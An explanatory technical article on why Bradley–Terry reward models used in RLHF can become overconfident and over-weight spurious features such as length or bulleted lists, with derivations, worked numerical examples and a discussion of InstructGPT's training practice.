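# Overconfident Bradley–Terry reward models and exaggerated feature weights

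## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers use such models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turns a raw language model into an assistant. People, or in some projects another AI system, compare the language model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into ratings.

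The usual way of fitting that formula can produce overconfident scores, where the gap between two responses is much larger than the agreement among judges warrants. The fitted model may also give too much credit to features that only sometimes accompany good answers, such as length or bulleted lists. How much of this excess credit is due to overconfidence is an open question.

### From judges to labels

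*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered comparisons for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 comparisons. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic instead collected choices during live conversations. At each turn, a crowdworker saw two possible replies and picked one to continue with. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was, but Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the data it used included neither ties nor strength of preference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*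 (2025) describes reducing judgments to one chosen and one rejected response as the most common practice, even when judges give graded ratings.

Each comparison produces a hard label, which records only the winner, whereas a soft label would give the probability that one response is better. If 60 of 100 judges would prefer a response, its hard label still shows only a win or a loss. Hard labels hide a good deal of disagreement. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. Repeated judgments could reveal this disagreement, but a response in a preference dataset is typically compared with one other response, once. By contrast, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a public chatbot leaderboard that uses the same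 formula to rate 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons.

### The formula and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and a large positive number becomes close to 100%. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

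Sun and colleagues give assumptions under which the formula describes human judges. Every response has a fixed true value. Each judge adds a personal bias to each response's value and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between a judge's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. $P(A \succ B)$ is then the share of judges who prefer A.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then fit the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means making the observed labels as probable as possible. Let $m$ be the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss for one comparison and its slope are

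$$L(m)=-\ln\sigma(m),\qquad \frac{dL}{dm}=-(1-\sigma(m))$$

The quantity $1-\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the outcome that did not happen. At a margin of zero, this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. At a margin of 1.1, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 0.29. At a margin of 4.6, both are about 0.01. Because the probability never reaches zero, increasing the margin always lowers the loss on a single hard label.

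The gradient with respect to the model's parameters θ carries the same factor:

$$\nabla_\theta L=-(1-\sigma(m))\,\big(\nabla_\theta r_{\text{preferred}}-\nabla_\theta r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore pull hardest on the parameters, and pairs that it already separates widely hardly pull at all.

### The right margin when judges disagree

Suppose that a share $q$ of judges prefers A, and let $m$ now stand for A's score minus B's. Averaged over the judges, the loss is

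$$-q\ln\sigma(m)-(1-q)\ln\sigma(-m)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(m)-q$. Votes for A push the margin up, votes for B push it down, and the two balance when $\sigma(m)=q$, that is, at

$$m^*=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The calibrated margin is the log-odds that a judge prefers A. It is ln 3, or about 1.1, if 75% of judges prefer A, ln 99, or about 4.6, if 99% do, and zero if they are evenly split. Two InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had divided the contractors in the same proportion, the split would have been roughly 84 to 16, and the calibrated margin about 1.6.

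Too large a margin can raise the loss substantially. On the pair with 75% agreement, the average loss is 0.56 at a margin of 1.1 and 1.16 at a margin of 4.6. The larger margin does much worse than scoring both responses the same, which gives a loss of 0.69.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that the expected Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true preference probabilities and the model's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. With unlimited data, the best fit therefore reproduces the true probabilities for every pair if some set of scores can express them. No scores can express preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C,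 C over A), so the best fit is then the closest approximation.

The theorem concerns the expected loss, but an actual dataset has only one label for most pairs. The loss on such a pair doesn't reflect the judges who would have disagreed with its label, so only similar pairs with the opposite preference can limit the margin. A model that treats similar pairs alike will settle near the calibrated margin, whereas a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately has little to keep its margins from growing too large.

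### Calibration and overfitting

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A model overfits when further training improves its fit to the training data but worsens its fit to new data. An epoch is one full pass over the training data.

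Overfitting can make a model overconfident without hurting its accuracy. When Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier, its log loss (the same kind of loss as the one above) on test images got worse late in training while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Similarly, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons could keep rising while its margins grew far too large, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin.

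The evidence on whether reward models are overconfident is mixed. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured how often the higher-scoring response won at each score difference. The reward models, typically trained for a single epoch, followed the logistic curve very closely when the data covered only helpfulness, and were slightly underconfident when it also included harmlessness comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore does not always produce overconfidence. However, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrects the probabilities from open reward models before using them because they may be overconfident. It sorts the predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the share of comparisons in its bin that the first response won.

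### The weight of a feature

A feature weight is the change in score when one feature of a response changes and the rest stays the same. In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between two responses. A neural network has no explicit feature weights, but a researcher can estimate one by editing a single feature of a response, scoring the response again and comparing the two scores.

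Suppose that two responses differ only in that one contains a bulleted list, and that judges prefer the one with the list 60% of the time. The calibrated weight for this feature is the one that reproduces the split, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that judges pick the factually correct answer 90% of the time when all else is equal, which gives correctness a calibrated weight of ln 9, or about 2.20. If the two effects are additive, a correct answer without a list has a margin of 1.79 over an incorrect answer with one, and should win 86% of the time.

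A calibrated weight depends on which other features the model can detect. Suppose instead that judges ignore lists, but the correct answer has the list in 60% of pairs and the incorrect one has it in the other 40%. Judges still choose correctly 90% of the time, so the response with the list wins 58% of comparisons. The best list weight is about 0.32 for a model that can't detect correctness and zero for one that can. The list is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the labels but is not what the judges are supposed to reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a basic limit of Bradley–Terry training. A label doesn't record which qualities decided the comparison, so the model has to rely on patterns across similar samples and tends to pick up surface correlations.

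### Scores that grow together and weights that shift

Two changes to a reward model are easy to confuse. A common rescaling multiplies all scores by the same positive factor. A change in relative weight alters the ratio of one feature's weight to another's. The table shows both changes in the example of lists and correctness.

| Reward model | List weight | Correctness weight | Correctness weight divided by list weight | Predicted wins of a correct answer without a list over an incorrect one with a list |
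|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.41 | 2.20 | 5.4 | 86% |
| All scores tripled | 1.22 | 6.59 | 5.4 | 99.5% |
| List weight alone multiplied by six | 2.43 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 44% |

Tripling every score makes the model badly overconfident but doesn't change any ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes the same effect in another setting, where scaling up a reward function brings the choices it predicts closer to certainty. To correct overconfidence, Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's outputs by one number chosen on held-out data and leaves accuracy unchanged. Temperature scaling can't fix the model with the inflated list weight, because that model ranks the incorrect answer first and dividing its scores doesn't change the order.

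The effect of a common rescaling depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-n selection, they sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score, so multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which one they keep. Sun and colleagues argue that any transformation that preserves the order is good enough for this kind of use. In their view, a reward model doesn't need to produce calibrated probabilities, which may be harder to achieve.

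Reinforcement learning is different. Developers usually train the language model, now called the policy, to earn a high score while paying a penalty for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the known solution to this problem:

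$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its starting probability times $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the objective equals $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

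The size of the scores therefore matters. If the starting policy produces two responses equally often, their scores differ by ln 3, and β is 1, the trained policy produces the higher-scoring response three times as often as the other. Tripling the scores raises that ratio to 27 to 1. This has the same effect as cutting β to a third, so a developer who retunes β for each reward model can undo a change that multiplies every score by the same factor. If β stays fixed, the larger scores move the policy further from its starting point than the developer intended.

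Some kinds of normalisation can also undo the inflated scale if they are applied to the rewards first. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) lists normalising reward outputs, for stability, among the standard steps of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues only shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. A shift does not affect the optimal policy, as Rafailov and colleagues show, so it cannot correct the scale either. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large-scale preference modelling, subtracts the mean score of a group of responses and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels a factor of three exactly. None of these procedures corrects the inflated list weight, so best-of-n selection would still pick the incorrect answer with the list, and reinforcement learning would still push the policy towards it.

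### The account in three links

The first claim in the case against the usual fit is that the model's score differences are larger than the uncertainty in the labels supports. A pair that divides judges then gets a score difference that would be appropriate if nearly all of them agreed. Anthropic's calibration curves are evidence against this claim for models trained for a single pass over their data.

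Second, each further epoch on the same comparisons is thought to push the margins further from their calibrated values. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) link the decline in reward models' performance after one epoch to the maximum-likelihood loss itself and to pairs with too few comparisons in the data. Many practitioners act on a similar view. For example, *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry model for a single epoch on the grounds that such models "are known to overfit beyond 1 epoch".

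The third link is that weights on partly predictive features grow as a result. If all weights grew by the same factor, the only effect would be overconfidence, which temperature scaling would correct. The claim adds something new only if the list weight grows by a larger factor than the correctness weight. This could plausibly happen. In the example, the 40% of pairs in which the list loses keep its weight down. If the model learns to fit those exceptions through other details of the text, they limit the weight less, and on data that the model can fit perfectly, no finite weight is optimal. Correctness has exceptions in only 10% of pairs, so the list weight has proportionally more room to grow.

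## A worked example: one feature that agrees with 70% of the labels

A model small enough to solve by hand can show how far memorisation inflates a feature weight, and whether it inflates the weight of a weak feature more than that of a strong one. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a dataset contains n pairs of responses, each with one hard label. In every pair one response is longer than the other, and the longer one won in 70% of pairs. These are the typical pairs, and the other 30% are the exceptions. Length is the only feature that the pairs share. Each pair also has a private detail, such as a phrase that occurs nowhere else in the data, and the reward model can memorise the pair's label by putting weight on that phrase. The margins are

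$$m_{\text{typ}}=w+b_{\text{typ}},\qquad m_{\text{exc}}=-w+b_{\text{exc}}$$

where w is the weight of length and b is the amount that the private detail adds to the margin. A fresh pair has a private detail that the model has never seen, so its margin is just w or −w.

Gradient descent starts with every weight at zero and repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. With very small steps, the weights change over time t as follows:

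$$\frac{dw}{dt}=0.7\,\sigma(-m_{\text{typ}})-0.3\,\sigma(-m_{\text{exc}}),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{a^2}{n}$$

The factor σ(−m), here called the pair's error, is the 1 − σ(m) from the earlier gradient. a is the size of the private detail relative to the length feature. n appears in ε because every pair contributes to the gradient on w, while only one pair contributes to the gradient on each private weight. The calculation assumes that memorisation is slow, meaning ε is much smaller than 1.

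### How the weight of length grows

At first the private contributions are negligible, so the equation for w becomes dw/dt = 0.7 − σ(w). w stops changing when σ(w) = 0.7, which happens at w = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This weight is calibrated because it gives the longer response in a fresh pair the correct probability of winning, 0.70.

Memorisation then begins to matter. Because w adjusts much faster than the private weights, it stays close to the point where its two gradients balance:

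$$0.7\,\sigma(-m_{\text{typ}})=0.3\,\sigma(-m_{\text{exc}})$$

An exception therefore always has 7/3 times the error of a typical pair, and the model memorises it 7/3 times as fast. If the private detail has added 3k to the margin of each typical pair, it has added 7k to the margin of each exception. Once the margins are large, σ(−m) is close to $e^{-m}$, and the balance becomes

$$0.7\,e^{-(w+3k)}=0.3\,e^{-(7k-w)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w=2k+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}=2k+0.42$$

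The two margins are then 5k + 0.42 and 5k − 0.42. If M is their midpoint, 5k, then w = 0.4M + 0.42. The exceptions had held down the weight of length. As the model memorises them, its errors on them shrink and w can rise.

The table gives exact solutions of the balance equation. The last column is the average loss on fresh pairs. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69.

| Midpoint margin M | Typical pairs' margin | Exceptions' margin | Weight of length | Probability for the longer response in a fresh pair | Loss on fresh pairs |
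|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 2.55 | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 5.43 | 4.57 | 2.43 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10.42 | 9.58 | 4.42 | 0.99 | 1.34 |

At training margins near 5, the weight of length has almost tripled, and the model predicts a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.70 for a fresh pair. Accuracy on fresh pairs is 70% in every row, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. In this case, dividing all scores by 2.9 fully reverses the damage and turns the 0.92 back into 0.70, because only length affects the score of a fresh response.

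The inflation comes from training on the same pairs repeatedly. If the model trains on each pair only once, it computes that pair's gradient before the private weight has moved, so the weight of length responds only to unmemorised pairs and stays around 0.85. From the second epoch onwards, the model has already partly memorised the exceptions.

### If memorisation is not slow

The two rate equations imply an exact relation, εw = 0.7b_typ − 0.3b_exc, which holds at every moment of training and for any ε. At large margins it gives

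$$\frac{w}{M}\to\frac{0.4}{1+\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 1, the limiting ratio is 0.2 instead of 0.4. At margins near 5, the weight of length is then only about 1.1, and the model gives a new pair a predicted probability of 0.75. Very fast memorisation hardly inflates the weight, because the model fits the labels using the private details before the weight of length can grow much.

With 10,000 pairs and private details the same size as the length feature, ε is 0.0001. The weight of length comes within 1% of 0.85 after about 20 units of time, while margins take about 1.4 million units to reach 5. The private details would need to be 100 times as large as the length feature for ε to reach 1. Two real responses differ in many details, which together could make a large private direction, so slow memorisation is an assumption about reward models. The figure of 0.92 is the most inflation this model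 gives at those margins.

### Why no finite weight is optimal

Data are linearly separable if some set of weights gives every training pair a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers every loss, so no finite set of weights can be the maximum-likelihood fit. The data in the worked example are separable however noisy the labels are, because each pair has a private detail whose weight can be set to fit that pair's label. A reward model with far more adjustable parameters than comparisons may also be able to separate its training data.

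Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. For a linear model and the logistic loss, they prove that

$$\mathbf{w}(t)=\hat{\mathbf{w}}\,\ln t+\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where **w** is the list of all weights. The vector **ŵ** is the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The reason is that a pair's gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margins, called the support vectors, and these determine the direction in which the weights grow.

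In the worked model, M grows logarithmically and is close to ln(1.09εt), so raising the margins from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5 did. The distance between the weights' direction and the max-margin direction shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, much more slowly than the training loss, which shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

The theorem covers both kinds of change distinguished earlier. The direction of the weight vector can turn at first, which changes the relative weights. In the long run the direction is fixed and all weights grow together, which is a common rescaling.

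Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier, for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They conclude that developers should watch the error rate and not stop training just because the validation loss rises. This advice is reasonable for a classifier that only needs to name the right class, but poor for a reward model used in reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty, because there the size of the score differences affects the trained policy.

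The opposite recommendation, to stop training early, follows when labels are noisy and probabilities matter. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) assume that the labels follow a logistic model and that the features outnumber the examples. They prove that gradient descent stopped at the right time becomes calibrated as the data grow. If it runs to convergence, its expected loss on new data goes to infinity and its calibration error stays above a positive constant. The weight of 0.85 in the worked model corresponds to stopping at the right time. In the proof, they choose that time using the true weights, which a developer does not know.

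They also find that, in a class of problems where only a few features matter, any model that fits all of the noisy training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, whereas a polynomial number is enough with early stopping. Rescaling all the weights equally cannot change accuracy, so this loss of accuracy must come from a change in relative weights.

All results about the limiting direction depend on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues show on a small dataset that Adam, which is widely used to train language models, does not converge to the max-margin solution that plain gradient descent approaches. Separable data has no finite optimum whichever optimiser is used, but the ratios in the worked model are specific to gradient descent.

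### Two features of different strength

With a single shared feature, memorisation only makes the model overconfident. Testing its effect on relative weights requires at least two shared features. Suppose one agrees with 80% of the labels and the other, independently, with 60%. Their calibrated weights are ln 4 = 1.39 and ln 1.5 = 0.41, so the weaker feature has 0.29 times the weight of the stronger.

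We can find the limiting ratio with a shortcut that applies when every training example is a support vector. All training margins in the max-margin solution are then equal, so the problem reduces to finding the smallest weights that make every margin 1. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) studies when this condition holds, and *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) reports that it usually does when features outnumber examples by enough. It holds in the worked model because every private weight is positive.

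When memorisation is slow, nearly all of the cost lies in the private weights. The shared weights therefore take the values that leave the least for the private details to do, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. For length alone, this means minimising

$$0.7\,(1-w)^2+0.3\,(1+w)^2$$

and the answer is w = 0.4, the same number as before. For two features, the conditions are

$$w_1+0.12\,w_2=0.6,\qquad 0.12\,w_1+w_2=0.2$$

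Each right-hand side is the share of labels that one feature agrees with minus the share it disagrees with. The 0.12 is the correlation between the features, which arises because both correlate with the label. The solution is w₁ = 0.584 and w₂ = 0.130. These weights sum to less than 1, so even pairs that both features predict correctly need some private weight, and the shortcut is valid.

The ratio of the weaker weight to the stronger has fallen from 0.29 to 0.22, although both weights have grown. When the training margins average 5, the stronger weight has grown from 1.39 to about 3.4 and the weaker from 0.41 to about 0.86, a ratio of 0.26. At an average margin of 10, the ratio is 0.24.

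If the features were fitted separately, the one with more exceptions would have proportionally more room to grow. Their limiting weights would be 0.6 and 0.2 times the margin, a ratio of 0.33, so the weaker feature would gain relative to the stronger one. The result here is different because the model fits both together. Least squares then assigns most of their overlap to the stronger feature, which more than cancels the gain.

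The result is not peculiar to 80% and 60%. For any two features of this kind with calibrated weights β₁ and β₂, the limiting ratio is

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}\to\frac{\sinh\beta_2}{\sinh\beta_1},\qquad \sinh\beta=\frac{e^{\beta}-e^{-\beta}}{2}$$

Because sinh grows faster than β, the stronger feature always gains weight relative to the weaker one. In the earlier example with correctness and lists, slow memorisation would raise the ratio of the two weights from 5.4 towards 10.7. The reward model would become badly overconfident and still give too many points for a list, but it would be less likely to prefer an incorrect answer with a list to a correct answer without one.

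### When one feature predicts every label

Suppose next that one shared feature agrees with every label and a second agrees with 70%. The model can fit all of the data without any private details. Let v be the weight of the perfect feature and w the weight of the partial one. The gradients on w balance when

$$0.7\,\sigma(-(v+w))=0.3\,\sigma(-(v-w))$$

At large margins the common factor $e^{-v}$ cancels, leaving w = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. The perfect feature's weight keeps growing like ln t, so the partial feature's relative weight is about 0.42/ln t. This ratio tends to zero slowly, falling to about 0.06 after 1,000 units of time and 0.03 after a million.

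*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proves a general version for linear models. As training time t grows, the influence of the partial feature relative to the fully predictive ones falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and it falls more slowly the more often the partial feature agrees with the labels. In the first steps of training, all examples have about the same error, so the model learns the correlation between the partial feature and the labels. Later, the fully predictive features make this correlation unnecessary, but by then the gradients are too small to undo it quickly. Stopping early therefore leaves the partial feature with more relative weight here than training longer would.

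### Inflated weights without memorisation

Weights can be inflated even when the data are not separable. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) study fits that have a finite optimum but many features relative to the number of observations. In one simulation they used 4,000 observations and 800 features, a ratio that is safe by common rules of thumb. The fitted coefficients clustered around 1.5 times their true values. With one feature for every ten observations, the factor was 1.17, and it approaches 1 as the ratio of features to observations goes to zero.

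A finite optimum exists only if the data are not separable. If the labels are coin flips, large datasets become separable once there is more than one feature for every two observations. Separability requires fewer features when the features predict the labels more strongly.

The factor of 1.5 was the same for large and small coefficients. Sur and Candès proved this for independent features, and *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extended the result to normally distributed features with any pattern of correlation. The extension matters for reward models because their features, such as length, lists and level of detail, tend to occur together. The systematic part of the inflation therefore rescales all coefficients by the same factor and gives no advantage to spurious features.

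The fitted coefficients also have a lot of random error around that common factor. In the simulation with 800 features, the true coefficients had a typical size of 5, and the fitted ones scattered around their inflated averages with a standard deviation of 4.7. So the relative weight of two features can be far off in any one fit, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

The random error also contributes to overconfidence. The constants that Sur and Candès report for this case imply that the true log-odds are on average only 0.48 times the predicted log-odds. A predicted probability of 0.88 corresponds to a real one of about 0.68. Dividing the scores by 1.5 would correct the average coefficient, but calibrating the probabilities would require dividing by more than 2.

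*Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that logistic regression with d features and n observations, both large, is overconfident at every predicted probability above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The proof assumes normally distributed features and labels that follow the logistic model exactly. Simulations with 100 features and between 4 and 100 observations per feature matched the formula closely. Logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs with 3,072 features each was also overconfident, although the photographs do not satisfy the assumptions.

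Bai and colleagues show that overconfidence is not inevitable for every model of this general type. They constructed an alternative to the logistic function that yields slight underconfidence for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Their main theorem applies to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic function. They also note that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, generally reduces overconfidence.

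These results support the claim that the usual fit is overconfident, and they don't depend on repeated training. But they apply to the exact minimum of the training loss, and a reward model trained for one epoch may stop well short of it, so they are compatible with Anthropic's calibration curves.

### When memorisation favours the spurious feature

In the worked model, the stronger feature gains weight relative to the weaker one. This suggests that memorisation should be harmful when the spurious feature is the stronger one, meaning it agrees with more labels than whatever signs of real quality the model can detect.

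Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, analyse such a case. Their linear model has a core feature that reflects the label, a spurious feature that matches the label in a majority of examples, and many noise features that serve the same purpose as the private details above. They compare two ways of fitting all of the training data:

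- If the model relies on the spurious feature, it has to memorise only the minority of examples where that feature points the wrong way. The sum of squared weights is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of minority examples.
- If it relies on the core feature, it has to memorise every example in which noise hides the core feature. The sum of squared weights is then at least a multiple of the total number of examples.

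Gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest weights, so it uses the spurious feature when the minority is small and the core feature is noisy. Under one set of such conditions, Sagawa and colleagues prove that a model with enough noise features misclassifies at least two thirds of the group it does worst on. A model without noise features can keep that error below one quarter. This difference in error comes from how the models weigh the features relative to each other.

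The proof requires the spurious feature to match at least 99.95% of labels, but the same pattern appears in simulations under milder conditions. In one simulation, the spurious attribute matched 90% of 3,000 training labels. The core signal was spread over 100 very noisy features, and even the best average of them would identify the label only about 84% of the time. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the core features were at least as clear as the spurious ones, or the two groups were the same size, larger models did better on the worst group.

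Image data gave similar results. In recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where hair colour correlated with gender, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for large ones.

Sagawa and colleagues gave extra weight to minority examples during training, which reduced small models' reliance on the spurious feature. The extra weight lost its effect in large models, which could memorise the minority examples. Without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Ordinary reward models are usually trained without such a correction, so a feature that agrees with 90% of the labels will have a large calibrated weight even without memorisation. Memorisation would add to the existing problem.

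A spurious feature can also gain weight when real quality predicts every label. Its relative weight fell to zero in the two-weight calculation, but there a single clean feature carried all the information about quality. In practice, a model may have to combine many features to recognise quality, and the combination may need larger weights as the number of examples grows. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this with images of handwritten digits. When this happens, using the spurious feature for most examples and the real features only for the few exceptions requires smaller weights overall than using the real features for everything.

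They prove that the max-margin solution uses this shortcut, and that its reliance on the spurious feature depends on how much smaller the weights can be when fitting only the exceptions instead of all the data. If they can be 1% as large, and the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, its weight is at least 0.8 in a solution whose smallest training margin is 1. Reversing the feature in a new example then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to make many correct predictions wrong. Correctness in a written answer is probably closer to this case than to a single clean feature, so longer training could increase a reward model's relative reliance on length even if its labels contained no noise.

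## InstructGPT and the practice of training for one epoch

In the worked example, the weight of length stays near its calibrated value through the first epoch and starts to rise in the second. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT overfitted sooner, within the first epoch, because of how each ranking was split into pairs.

### Overfitting within a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues found that if they simply shuffled the comparisons from all rankings into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. In a ranking of K responses, each response appears in K−1 comparisons and can contribute to that many separate updates of the model's parameters. A ranking of nine responses, for example, produces 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. Because contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, one pass over the comparisons amounts to between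 three and eight passes over the responses.

The private details in the worked example suggest how this happens. If the best response in a ranking contains a unique phrase, training on the first pair with that response raises the phrase's weight, and the model can then predict the later pairs partly from memory. The later pairs also add less information than the same number of unrelated labels would. Nine responses form 36 pairs but have only 362,880 possible orders, so recording one order takes about 18 bits, whereas 36 unrelated labels would take 36 bits. Because one contractor supplies the whole ranking, a careless reading of one response can also make up to eight labels wrong.

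Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by treating all comparisons from a ranking as one element of a batch, the group of examples from which the training program computes an update. The program then computes all 36 gradients with the same parameters, before the model has learned anything about the nine responses, and applies them together. If the responses start with equal scores, every pair has an error of 0.5, and the combined push on each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. The top response gets a push of +8, the next one +6, and so on down to −8 for the last. (Zhu and colleagues prove a theorem about what a single gradient step learns, to which the next section turns.)

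The loss for a ranking is the average over its pairs:

$$L=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that without the division, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. Grouping also saves computation, since the model needs to process each response only once.

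The change greatly improved both validation accuracy and log loss. Rescaling all the scores by the same positive factor can't change accuracy, so the overfitting in InstructGPT must have distorted the order of the scores as well as their size. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from less memorisation, because grouping also changed the influence of long rankings relative to short ones.

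### When held-out loss rises and accuracy holds

Longer training can also raise held-out loss without lowering accuracy, as Guo and colleagues saw in an image classifier. This happens because the loss on a wrongly ordered pair grows almost as fast as its margin, while the loss on a correctly ordered pair is soon close to zero and can fall little further.

Suppose that every held-out margin is 3 in size, and that further training stretches it to 4 without changing any signs. The loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02 on each correctly ordered pair and rises from 3.05 to 4.02 on each wrongly ordered pair. The increase on one wrong pair cancels the decrease on about 32 right ones, so the average loss rises unless accuracy exceeds 97%. Reward models trained on human labels are usually far less accurate than that. In one test with InstructGPT data, they predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied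 their training labels 72.4% of the time.

The log loss has two parts. Let d be the first response's score minus the second's, and let $q_d$ be the share of held-out pairs with that difference in which the first response won. Then

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_d\,\|\,\sigma(d))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[H(q_d)\big],\qquad H(q)=-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is the loss that would remain if the model assigned the right probability to every score difference. It depends only on how well the scores sort the pairs. Multiplying all scores by a common factor changes the first term but not the second.

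Rising loss with level accuracy is therefore a sign of overconfidence, though it isn't proof. The second term can also grow while accuracy holds, for example if near-certain and doubtful pairs end up with similar margins. To check, a developer can save the model at several points in training and apply temperature scaling, dividing the held-out margins at each point by whatever number gives the lowest loss. If the rescaled loss stays flat while the best divisor keeps growing, the scores have only grown by a common factor. If the rescaled loss rises too, the damage goes beyond scale, and the relative weights have probably changed for the worse.

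InstructGPT shows the split at a different stage of training. Before building reward models, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written demonstrations for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to worsen after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the output. The researchers picked the final model by its reward score.

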